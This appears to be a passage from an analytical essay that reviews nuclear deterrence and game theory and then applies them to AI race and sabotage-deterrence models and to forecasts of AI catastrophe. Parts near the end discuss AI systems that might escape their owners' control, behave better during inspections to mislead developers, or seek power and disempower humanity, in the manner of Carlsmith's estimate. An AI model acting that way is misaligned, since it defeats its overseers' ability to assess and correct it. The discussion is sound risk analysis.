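Critics also complained that strategists took armed force for granted and neglected disarmament. Bull knew the case for disarmament well. He had been an assistant to Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who campaigned for it, before attacking Noel-Baker's book in 1959. He argued that people would always be able to make weapons again, so disarmament could leave states with fewer and cruder weapons but not remove their capacity for organised violence. He granted that the profession would stay controversial. Betts quotes his explanation that strategists ask "What shall the state do with its military force?" People who think the state should have no such force will never value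 the answer as they value a doctor's advice.

Bull largely accepted the third charge, that strategists made unrealistic assumptions about politics. He thought much of their precision came from leaving out political variety and change. He had joked that the "strategic man" in their arguments turns out to be "a university professor of unusual intellectual subtlety". The Harvard political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, who gave a memorial lecture on Bull in 1985, said that Bull did not believe in the ordinary rationality of states and always allowed for folly and miscalculation. Soon after Bull, Brodie made much the same complaint about Vietnam.

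The last charge was that the strategists' methods were pseudo-scientific. Bull replied that most civilian strategists "have made no use at all of game theory" and would be at a loss to explain it. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) gives evidence that supports him. Of 177 nuclear strategists outside government in one survey, only two were mathematicians. Donald Brennan estimated in 1965 that the Hudson Institute's reports might fill twenty feet of shelves, and that he could count on one hand the pages that discussed concepts from game theory.

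This refutes Blackett's claim that game theory had done great harm, but it does not answer Green's objections to Kahn's casualty figures, because Kahn did not get them from game theory. It also does not answer Rapoport's subtler claim, as O'Neill reads it, that the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect that pure reasoning could solve nuclear dilemmas. A general who knew no game theory could still have that expectation.

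Bull concluded that the strategists had sometimes made errors but had "served us well". He was not a neutral judge, since he had met Schelling in 1957 and acknowledged a special debt to him in his own book on arms control. But he defended the strategists as well-informed people whose judgement was worth having, the way he might have defended historians or diplomats. If he was right, they deserved a hearing but could not claim the authority of science.

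### Game theory after Schelling

In his survey, O'Neill also identifies a technical fault that the critics mostly missed. When Ellsberg, Snyder and Schelling analysed threats with matrices, they usually assumed probabilities for the enemy's moves and then worked out the best reply. This is decision theory, and its mathematics is centuries old. Game theorists try to deduce what the enemy will do from what he stands to gain or lose. The difference matters for the critical-risk formula because it takes the probability of retaliation as given. An analyst who assumes a 40% probability that the victim will retaliate has not explained why the victim would do so.

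In the 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled hoping, "and I now think mistakenly", that game theory might be redirected towards applications in fields such as economics, political science and law. With a few exceptions, game theorists had stayed "at the mathematical frontier". Policymakers had shown little interest either. When Schelling included two-by-two matrices in an article on arms control, the editor made him remove them in case they intimidated readers.

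He may have been too pessimistic about the mathematicians. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the economist Roger Myerson traces much of modern game theory to Schelling's book. John Harsanyi first showed an interest in games without binding agreements in a 1961 footnote responding to Schelling's criticism. In 1964 Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with raising the question of how people can commit themselves to threats and promises, which earlier theorists had assumed away. Harsanyi and Selten then did much of the work that made it possible to analyse such commitments. So by 1980 some leading mathematical game theorists had spent years on Schelling's questions.

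### Threats that nobody would carry out

A small game shows what was missing. A nuclear-armed defender has threatened a nuclear strike if a challenger seizes its ally. The challenger first decides whether to seize the ally, and the defender then decides how to respond. The payoffs are invented, and the challenger's is listed first.

| | Defender plans to give way | Defender plans to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
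| **Challenger holds back** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Challenger seizes the ally** | 10, −10 | −90, −100 |

The table has two equilibria. In one, the challenger seizes the ally and the defender gives way. In the other, the defender plans to retaliate and the challenger holds back. The defender loses nothing by planning to retaliate as long as the challenger holds back. But if the challenger does seize the ally, the defender has to choose between losing 10 by giving way and losing 100 by retaliating, so he will give way. A challenger who works this out will seize the ally despite the threat.

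Selten's remedy was to require each player's plan to be the best one at every point where he might have to act, including points the players never expect to reach. Game theorists call an equilibrium that passes this test subgame perfect. The equilibrium in which the challenger holds back fails because it depends on a threat that the defender would not carry out. If the challenger were instead attacking the defender's own territory, and the defender would lose 120 by giving way, he would prefer to retaliate and lose 100, so the threat would be credible. This is why Kahn's Type II deterrence was so much harder than deterring an attack on the United States itself.

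A defender can also make a threat credible by staking his reputation on it. Suppose that if he gives way, challengers will go on to take ten other allies, each worth 10 to him. He would then lose 110 by giving way, so he would rather retaliate. Myerson finds this idea in Schelling and uses it to explain why governments react strongly to tiny violations of their borders. Staking a reputation works best for threats that a government can survive carrying out, because a president whose cities have just been destroyed has few allies left to protect and little use for a reputation.

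### Deterring someone who doesn't know you

In 1967 and 1968, Harsanyi published a way to analyse games in which players do not know each other's payoffs. He treated each player as one of several possible types, with a probability for each. In the example, the challenger might face an ordinary defender, with the payoffs in the table, or a vengeful one who would rather retaliate than give way. If 15% of defenders are vengeful, seizing the ally has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90, or −5. The challenger therefore holds back, even though the defender is probably bluffing.

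This gives the same result as the critical-risk formula, but the probability of retaliation now comes from what the defender wants. The challenger can also learn from what the defender does. Suppose only 5% of defenders are vengeful, so the challenger would expect to gain by seizing the ally. The defender then stations troops on the ally's border at considerable expense. If every vengeful defender would do this but only one ordinary defender in five would, the chance that this defender is vengeful rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%, and the challenger should hold back. A speech alone would have left the chance at 5%, because any ordinary defender could make one too. An ordinary defender will also be tempted to send troops if it would rather bear the expense than lose the ally, so the theorist has to work out the players' actions and beliefs together.

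Harsanyi's method clarified how a threat can work when everyone suspects a bluff, but it did not resolve Rapoport's objection that the probabilities in such analyses are not based on any record of past events. An analyst still has to assume a starting share of vengeful defenders, and in this example the choice between 5% and 15% determines whether the challenger attacks.

### Was the classical theory consistent?

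Before these methods existed, strategists often dealt with threats that were not credible by appealing to irrationality. Brodie wrote in 1959 that, to be deterred, an enemy must expect the United States to be "vindictive and irrational" if he attacks. Schelling also thought that a leader could gain by seeming less than fully rational. The political scientist Frank Zagare argues in *Explaining the Long Peace* that this made the classical theory logically inconsistent. It treated each superpower's leaders as rational when being deterred and irrational when deterring the other side. A theorist who can assume either rationality or irrationality can explain any outcome, so no outcome can count against the theory.

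The objection is partly right. A strategist can avoid the contradiction by assuming that leaders are rational but unsure of each other, since in the last example a 15% chance of facing a vengeful defender was enough to deter. Schelling also discussed leaders who rationally commit in advance to something they would not want to do later. But the contradiction is a serious problem for anyone who uses Chicken to explain why there was no nuclear war. If one player moves first and the other sees the move, the first should drive straight and the second should swerve. A theorist then has to explain why neither superpower took this advantage.

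Zagare's alternative is a game in which both governments decide at the same time whether to attack, and a government that has waited can still retaliate. He assumes that each would rather fight a nuclear war than submit, which makes retaliation credible. The game then has two subgame perfect equilibria, one in which both attack and another in which both wait but would retaliate if attacked. Both governments prefer the second, so Zagare thinks sensible leaders would choose it. He has shown that rational leaders can deter each other without pretending to be mad.

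But he gets this result by changing the payoffs. Brodie and Schelling had appealed to irrationality because they doubted that a leader would want to destroy a second country after losing his own. Zagare assumes that the leader would want to. This may well be true of many leaders, but no theorem could establish it. Zagare also notes that showing deterrence to be consistent with rational choice does not show that it is robust.

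The second equilibrium raises another difficulty, which Myerson thinks is unavoidable. Many games have several equilibria that pass every test of rationality. Harsanyi and Selten spent years looking for a rule that would use only the payoffs to pick one equilibrium in every game. Schelling had already objected that any such rule would work only if the players generally accepted it, and that they might just as well accept a different one. In practice, players rely on focal points, such as customs and precedents.

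Myerson reaches the surprising conclusion that a government has to coordinate with the enemies it wants to deter. If they do not understand which actions it will punish, its threats will not influence them. He illustrates this with the ancient Athenians, who ruled most of the islands in the Aegean. The people of Melos, who were Dorians, argued that Athens was known for subduing islands settled by Ionians, so it could spare Melos without looking weak. The Athenians thought that their subjects expected them to rule every island and that sparing Melos would start a revolt, so they destroyed it. Either understanding could have been an equilibrium. An analyst would have to know a good deal about Greek politics to find out which one the islanders held, and Bull had accused the scientific school of neglecting this kind of knowledge.

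### What could test the theory

In a 1967 review of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, Bull wrote that there could be "no substitute for studying the record" of what governments do and think. He accepted that principles of rational strategy could suggest hypotheses about that record, but not replace it. There was almost no record of nuclear war to study. Betts points out that the victims of the only two nuclear attacks had no means of retaliating, and that the rest of the data came from physics and engineering. Alain Enthoven, one of McNamara's young analysts, once told a general, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." This was a fair answer to a claim of superior experience, but Enthoven's own theories had no experience of nuclear war behind them either.

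Scholars therefore turned to crises in which one government had tried to deter another from doing something less drastic. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), examined eleven American attempts between the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They found that challengers tended to look for a way around a threat, and seldom simply defied it or submitted to it. In Berlin, Soviet forces closed the roads and railways instead of attacking. The Americans then had to decide whether to fire the first shot, while Stalin could reopen the routes whenever he liked. A model in which the challenger can only attack or hold back leaves out options like the blockade.

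This is strong evidence against using the simple models to guide policy, but weaker evidence against the underlying theory, because a theorist can add a third row to the matrix for a blockade. The theory George and Smoke discussed was also slightly neater than the one the strategists had written. O'Neill notes that they dropped Snyder's assumed probabilities of a Soviet attack when explaining one of his models, which turned a decision problem into a game.

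The journal *World Politics* published a debate about such evidence in January 1989. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal argued that historians who study crises mostly see cases where deterrence was already in trouble. When a threat works well, nobody challenges it, so there is no crisis to write about. Suppose governments have 100 opportunities to attack a neighbour. They do nothing in 90 of them, and the other ten lead to crises, six of which end in an attack. A historian who studies only the crises will find that deterrence failed 60% of the time, although governments attacked at only 6% of the opportunities.

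The 6% figure can mislead just as badly. If the government had no wish to attack in 85 of the 90 quiet cases, threats had nothing to do with its restraint in those cases. That leaves 15 real tests, six of them failures, for a failure rate of 40%. A scholar can't choose between 6%, 40% and 60% without knowing what leaders wanted to do in the cases where they did nothing, and leaders seldom left a record of attacks they had not seriously considered.

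This problem has also affected attempts to count cases. In a 1984 study of 54 cases in which one state tried to deter an attack on another, Paul Huth and Bruce Russett judged that a little over half had succeeded. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein later re-examined the same cases and rejected most of them, often because they saw no good evidence that anyone had intended to attack. Statistical work has been somewhat more useful for testing specific advice. According to *Explaining the Long Peace*, more than one large study has cast doubt on the bargaining tactics that Schelling recommended in *Arms and Influence*.

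Lebow and Stein also argued in the 1989 debate that leaders often attack because of political pressures at home and misjudge the other side's strength and resolve. Their cases included Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel, which President Sadat ordered although Israel had the stronger army. Defenders of the theory can reply that Sadat found the existing situation intolerable. In the critical-risk formula, not attacking was worth so little to him that even a likely defeat did not deter him. That may be true, but a theorist who infers Sadat's payoffs from his decision to attack could explain any attack the same way. To test the theory, the theorist would have to estimate the payoffs beforehand from other evidence, such as Sadat's speeches and the state of the Egyptian economy, and then see whether the prediction held.

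Even if a theory passed such tests, most of the evidence would come from wars between conventional armies. Sadat, for example, risked losing an army and perhaps his office. A scholar who applies the results to nuclear threats has to assume that leaders respond to the risk of losing every large city in roughly the way they respond to much smaller risks.

The long absence of nuclear war seems to offer more direct evidence, but it counts heavily only against high estimates of the danger. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 75 years after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 would have been only about 2%. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been 47%, and at 0.1% it would have been 93%. The record therefore favours the 0.1% estimate over the 1% estimate by a factor of only about two, although the estimates themselves differ by a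 factor of ten.

We also can't tell from the record why the peace lasted. Leaders may have feared retaliation, as deterrence theorists believe. They may also have remembered the Second World War, been fairly content with what they had, or been lucky on the few occasions when a false alarm reached them. Zagare thinks that deterrence worked because leaders were rational as well as human, while Field concluded nearly the opposite from the same peace.

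## Deterrence and race models applied to advanced AI

Some people who write about advanced AI hope to reproduce the long nuclear peace, although nobody has settled why it lasted. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that great powers could use the threat of sabotage to deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI. They named this proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), and they cite Herman Kahn. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

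Other authors have modelled AI development as a race in which competitors skimp on safety. Rapoport and Green would have asked much the same questions about both kinds of work: whether anyone has measured the payoffs, whether the players are single rational actors, whether the game stays the same during play, and whether the conclusion still holds if the assumptions change modestly.

### The argument for MAIM

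Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that it might dominate every rival, including nuclear-armed ones.
2. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the system.
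3. They would therefore rather sabotage its project than wait, starting with covert interference and going as far as missile strikes on data centres.
4. They could do so, because the project needs huge data centres that are hard to hide, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.
5. A state that foresees all this will not make the attempt.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors.

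This is a prediction, but its authors also base policy advice on it. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that they expected MAIM to become "the default regime" and advised the United States on what it had to tell its rivals to make the arrangement work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney, who write for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that they could not tell whether the paper described how states will behave or how they should. A reply posted under their article defended the paper overall but granted that this could have been clearer. Green had accused Schelling of similarly blurring description and prescription.

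The two claims need different evidence. If China would attack American data centres whatever anyone recommends, American officials need to prepare for that, even if they think it a terrible way to run the world. If China probably wouldn't, advising both governments to adopt the practice might create a new danger.

### What the threat has to cost

The critical-risk formula shows how likely sabotage must be to succeed for the proposal to work. Suppose a government would gain 100 by reaching superintelligence alone and would get 0 if every government held back. If sabotage stopped its project, it would lose only what it had spent, say 10. The critical risk is then 100/110, so the government would have to believe that sabotage had more than about a 91% chance of success to be deterred from racing. Nuclear retaliation could deter at much lower probabilities.

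Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made this objection without a formal model. They argued that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as it would if a rival destroyed the programme, so the state may as well continue.

Sabotage is also unlikely to succeed so reliably. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

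A government can increase the loss by threatening things other than the AI project. If the loss rises from 10 to 400, the critical risk falls to 100/500, or 20%. But Abecassis observes that this replaces deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, with deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response. Strategists often consider punishment more likely to lead to escalation.

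The most fragile assumption is again that holding back is worth 0, which is true only if the rival holds back too. If a government expects its rival to win the race, holding back may be worth −100, and the formula gives 200/110. This is more than 1, so no probability of sabotage would deter the government. For deterrence to work, a government has to believe that the threats will stop its rival as well, and a single worrying intelligence report could make it doubt this.

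Nobody has measured these payoffs or the saboteur's. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 60% chance that an American lead would end in their own subjugation, which they value at −100, and that a successful attack would remove this danger. If the attack might also start a war, which they value at −300, they should attack only if they think the chance of war is below 20%. If the attack would only halve the danger, the threshold drops to 10%. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders could easily think the risk of war is higher than that.

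Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to prevent superintelligence. A rival that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might also push it towards safer ones. These are benefits if the threats don't start a war. But the reply makes the theory hard to test, because MAIM can be credited with deterring a rival that stops and with slowing or exposing one that continues. Zagare made a similar complaint about classical deterrence theory.

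The argument also relies heavily on states being rational. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if states are rational and do not cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable". But if leaders usually refuse to start wars over what a technology might do in two years, they may not escalate at all, and the threat will not be credible. Wildeford and Delaney think this is likely because governments regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but it took two atomic bombings to change people's minds, and a MAIM regime would have to form before anything comparable happened.

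Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives about a 25% chance that these dynamics would slow AI development by at least six months.

### What counts as a violation

A nuclear attack is a single event that radar can detect and officials can usually trace to its source. Wildeford and Delaney list this clarity among the conditions that made MAD work, and think AI development mostly lacks it. A company can automate a little more of its research each month. An American government could use what strategists call salami tactics, taking many steps so small that none seems worth a war.

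Hendrycks and Khoja think precise red lines are unnecessary. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested it. Delaney points out that Russian aircraft near NATO territory are deterred to some extent, although nobody has published exactly when NATO would shoot one down. But in both examples the violation is obvious once it happens, as a national blackout would be. A foreign intelligence agency could watch a data center for months without learning whether the AI systems inside were designing their successors or writing ordinary software.

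Mistakes would therefore be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that one in ten large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that an agency judges 90% of real bids and 90% of harmless projects correctly. Out of 100 projects, it would flag nine real bids and nine harmless ones, so half of its attacks would hit harmless projects. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoia. Mazarr repeated the warning in 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

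Inspections would reduce the errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to demand them under threat of sabotage. Abecassis found this circular, because a state can't make the threat unless it can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it can't tell that without inspections. Spying might solve this, since an agency can start without the rival's permission, but it would have to produce good enough intelligence early enough to support a credible threat.

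It is also uncertain how long the warning would last. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for several rounds of warnings and minor sabotage. Abecassis thought a recursion might go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. He would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which inspectors could see, but this would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

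The game also changes as governments play it. A credible threat against large data centres gives governments a reason to build smaller ones, put them underground or spread training across many sites, and each of these makes the threat less credible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open questions in the field, finds that security in AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defends this kind of deterrence as better than a race, but warns that if covert sabotage were no longer feasible, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

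### Opposite lessons from the Cold War

Mazarr's most basic objection is that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argues that the nuclear peace rested on protected second-strike forces, whereas MAIM depends on both sides remaining able to carry out a disabling attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference, saying that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and that their parallel with MAD is only "pedagogical". They add that a saboteur does not need to survive a first strike or even to be identified, since the mere likelihood of sabotage can deter a project. This answers several of the objections from Wildeford and Delaney, who judge MAIM as a system of retaliation. It also means that the long nuclear peace provides almost no evidence for MAIM. A better Cold War comparison might be the unprotected missiles that Ellsberg did not want in Europe because they frightened the enemy and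 were easy to destroy.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other technically, and make their societies and computing systems more resilient. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend something similar and say they took their inspiration from what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most tasks as well as people can.

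Authors who draw on the same history give opposite advice about protecting AI facilities. Mazarr wants governments to disperse, hide and harden them. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should favour remote data centres, which a rival could destroy with less loss of life, and should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity.

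RAND's version is closer to what happened in the Cold War, but its analogy also has a weakness. Unlike a bomber in a shelter, which mostly sits idle, a hardened data centre goes on producing whatever the rival feared, so protecting it may make the rival more anxious to act before the work is finished. Mazarr avoids this problem by predicting that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, through many small steps, with no moment at which one state could seize control. He concedes that "this could all change" if a single profound threshold appeared. Hendrycks and colleagues expect roughly such a threshold, and much of the disagreement about deterrence stems from this difference in technical forecasts.

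The political scientist James Fearon doubts the first step of the MAIM argument. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a far superior AI could not reliably disarm a nuclear power, because the attacker could not rehearse the attack and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, a state that fell behind in AI would keep its nuclear deterrent and have much less reason to risk a war. Mueller replies in the same collection, in effect, that this depends on whether leaders believe their deterrent would survive.

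### Racing to the precipice

The first well-known formal model of an AI race is much simpler and openly hypothetical. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

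A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.9 × 0.595, or about 0.54. Both teams therefore cut safety until they reach 0.5, where going down to 0.4 would reduce a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.238. The chance of a disaster is then 50%, and each team has half the expected payoff it would have had if both had stayed at full safety.

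In general, teams in this position choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. The results change quickly with the inputs:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*µ*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

In every version of the model that the paper analyses, disaster is less likely when there is less enmity between teams, and when the technology rewards skill more than recklessness. The model can't be used to estimate the actual risk, because halving the enmity in it can remove the danger entirely, and nobody knows how to tell whether the enmity between two laboratories is 0.5 or 1. The paper doesn't use it for that purpose. It describes the model as a simplified one that "may be of use" in planning and regulation, and suggests building trust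 and encouraging teams to merge, which are sensible ideas even without the model.

Surprisingly, information increases the danger in the race model. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, or everyone's. An official might conclude that governments should keep AI progress secret.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research.

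The two models differ mainly in timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, so it can use what it learns about its rivals only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and retaliate, as Rapoport's experimental subjects could over 300 rounds. Real laboratories make new decisions every month, so the later model seems the better guide to transparency. A reader who had seen only the earlier model could have reached the wrong policy conclusion, even though its derivation is valid.

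### How much the newer models settle

Fudenberg and Koh cite Schelling for the idea that rivals may restrain themselves when both want to avoid a bad outcome. In an invented example, their firms' profits grow by 10% a year when both race and by 5% when both keep pace with safety research. Both firms would be better off with restraint if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year, but that doesn't guarantee they would choose it. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, while at high risk restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At risks in between, both are equilibria, and the firms could end up in either.

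The result depends on which range the world is in, which Fudenberg and Koh do not claim to know. A government would need a good estimate of the risk to find out.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a cruder game that makes this easier to see. Two companies repeatedly choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development is faster, and the company that gets further wins a prize of 100, which the two split if they tie. A company that always chooses unsafe development faces the maximum risk of losing everything. If the companies must be either always safe or always unsafe, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe when that maximum risk is below about 51.5%, and for both to be safe when it is above about 92.1%. Between these figures, either equilibrium is possible.

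The size of the prize hardly affects the lower threshold, which moves only to about 54% if the prize is 20 instead of 100. The winner-take-all rule matters much more. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, as might happen if customers bought from both companies, the thresholds fall to about 28% and 33%. At a maximum risk of 40%, this change switches the game's only equilibrium from unsafe to safe. The first question in applying the result to real companies is therefore how much the second-placed company keeps, and today's AI industry has several large firms with paying customers.

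People who played the same game in an experiment acted less safely when they fell behind, which a fixed strategy cannot capture. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading AI models play the game and found that their policies were more extreme than people's. That may matter if companies start to delegate such decisions to AI models.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, goes furthest in quantifying the race. The paper models the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%.

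Gan says his figures describe a scenario and "are not estimates". The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research, and calculates how much they must care about winning to choose that share. Given his other assumptions, ordinary impatience and indifference to other people's risk explain less than a tenth of the incentive, so he attributes the rest to the contest for first place. Because he infers the laboratories' preferences from their behaviour, that behaviour cannot also count as evidence that they are optimising as he supposes. The same problem arises when Sadat's payoffs are inferred from his attack.

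He did test other assumptions and reports where they fail. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no level of concern about winning makes laboratories choose the research share he assumed. The share of the danger he attributes to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. It is over 90% if he removes the contest first and 65% if he averages the two possible orders. With a full-speed danger of 25%, the figures are 69% and 44%.

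Gan also omits a risk that could affect the case for slowing down. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon's paper, argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments may misjudge each other. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues there that speed itself is the danger because it leads companies to cut corners. Gan counts only the risk from speed. If each extra month also carried a 0.5% chance of war, the additional 51 months would bring a chance of about 23%. That is still much less than the 71 percentage points by which his common rule reduces the danger, so his advice would still hold in the main case. But if the danger at full speed were 25%, a slowdown could reduce it by at most 25 points, and the choice would be much closer.

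Gan nevertheless judges a real policy, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to adopt safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. In the Axios report *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each laboratory still gains as much by going faster.

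This conclusion depends on almost none of his numbers. It follows from assuming that companies race to be first and that audits do not change the value of being first. It is therefore more robust than the 69-month figure, though it could fail if an audit delayed a release long enough for a company to lose its lead.

### Companies, and machines with aims of their own

Most of these models have either states or companies as players, but not both. Gan's model includes laboratories but no governments, while the governments in MAIM appear to control their laboratories. Delaney treats the United States as one decision-maker, though he acknowledges that private companies make many of the key decisions. He expects the government to take more control if China begins sabotage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly assumes two identical players. It defends this as consistent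 with the race between the United States and China, but grants that companies and smaller states may belong in the model.

The simplification matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, which governments owned. If China threatened the United States over a training run, the president might not know the run was happening, and might need months and a new law to stop it. Abecassis adds that a government may leave its companies alone because it fears that any interference would make it lose the race. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Kreps and colleagues collection, argue that ordinary arms control can't work for AI because military and civilian systems are so often identical. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable. Companies would be partners in the agreement and would join because it was profitable.

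Nuclear weapons also have no preferences. Wildeford and Delaney note that they are inert and very hard to launch without an order, whereas an advanced AI system might escape its owners' control. All the authors discussed here recognize this risk. If the winner of the race may lose control of its own system, winning is worth less and rivals have a stronger common interest in restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" to explain why leaders might run the risk anyway. A leader who really felt that way would have an enmity above 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a case they left outside the scope of their paper.

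The race models represent this danger as a probability that falls as safety work increases, much as an engineer would treat the risk of a reactor fire. Gan describes it as the danger that an AI model pursues goals its developers did not intend, but he still represents it in his equations as a monthly rate. Unlike a reactor, an AI system with aims of its own might behave better during inspections, which would lead its developers to overestimate their safety knowledge. A strategist who took this possibility seriously would have to model the AI system as a separate player, with payoffs even harder to guess than those of the Soviet leadership.

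## Probability estimates and forecasts about advanced AI

Race and deterrence models of AI need figures that nobody can look up, such as the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe and the number of years before it can replace human researchers. Forecasters have estimated both. Green's complaint about invented inputs fits the catastrophe estimates much better than the timeline estimates, because nobody has ever observed an AI catastrophe, while new evidence about what AI can do arrives every month.

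### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) contains one of the most careful estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it was that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. He divided the scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

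| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
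| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Raising the two 40% figures to 57% would have been enough to pass 10%. *AI Probability Trees*, a summary of his argument, notes that he no longer fully endorses the original figures.

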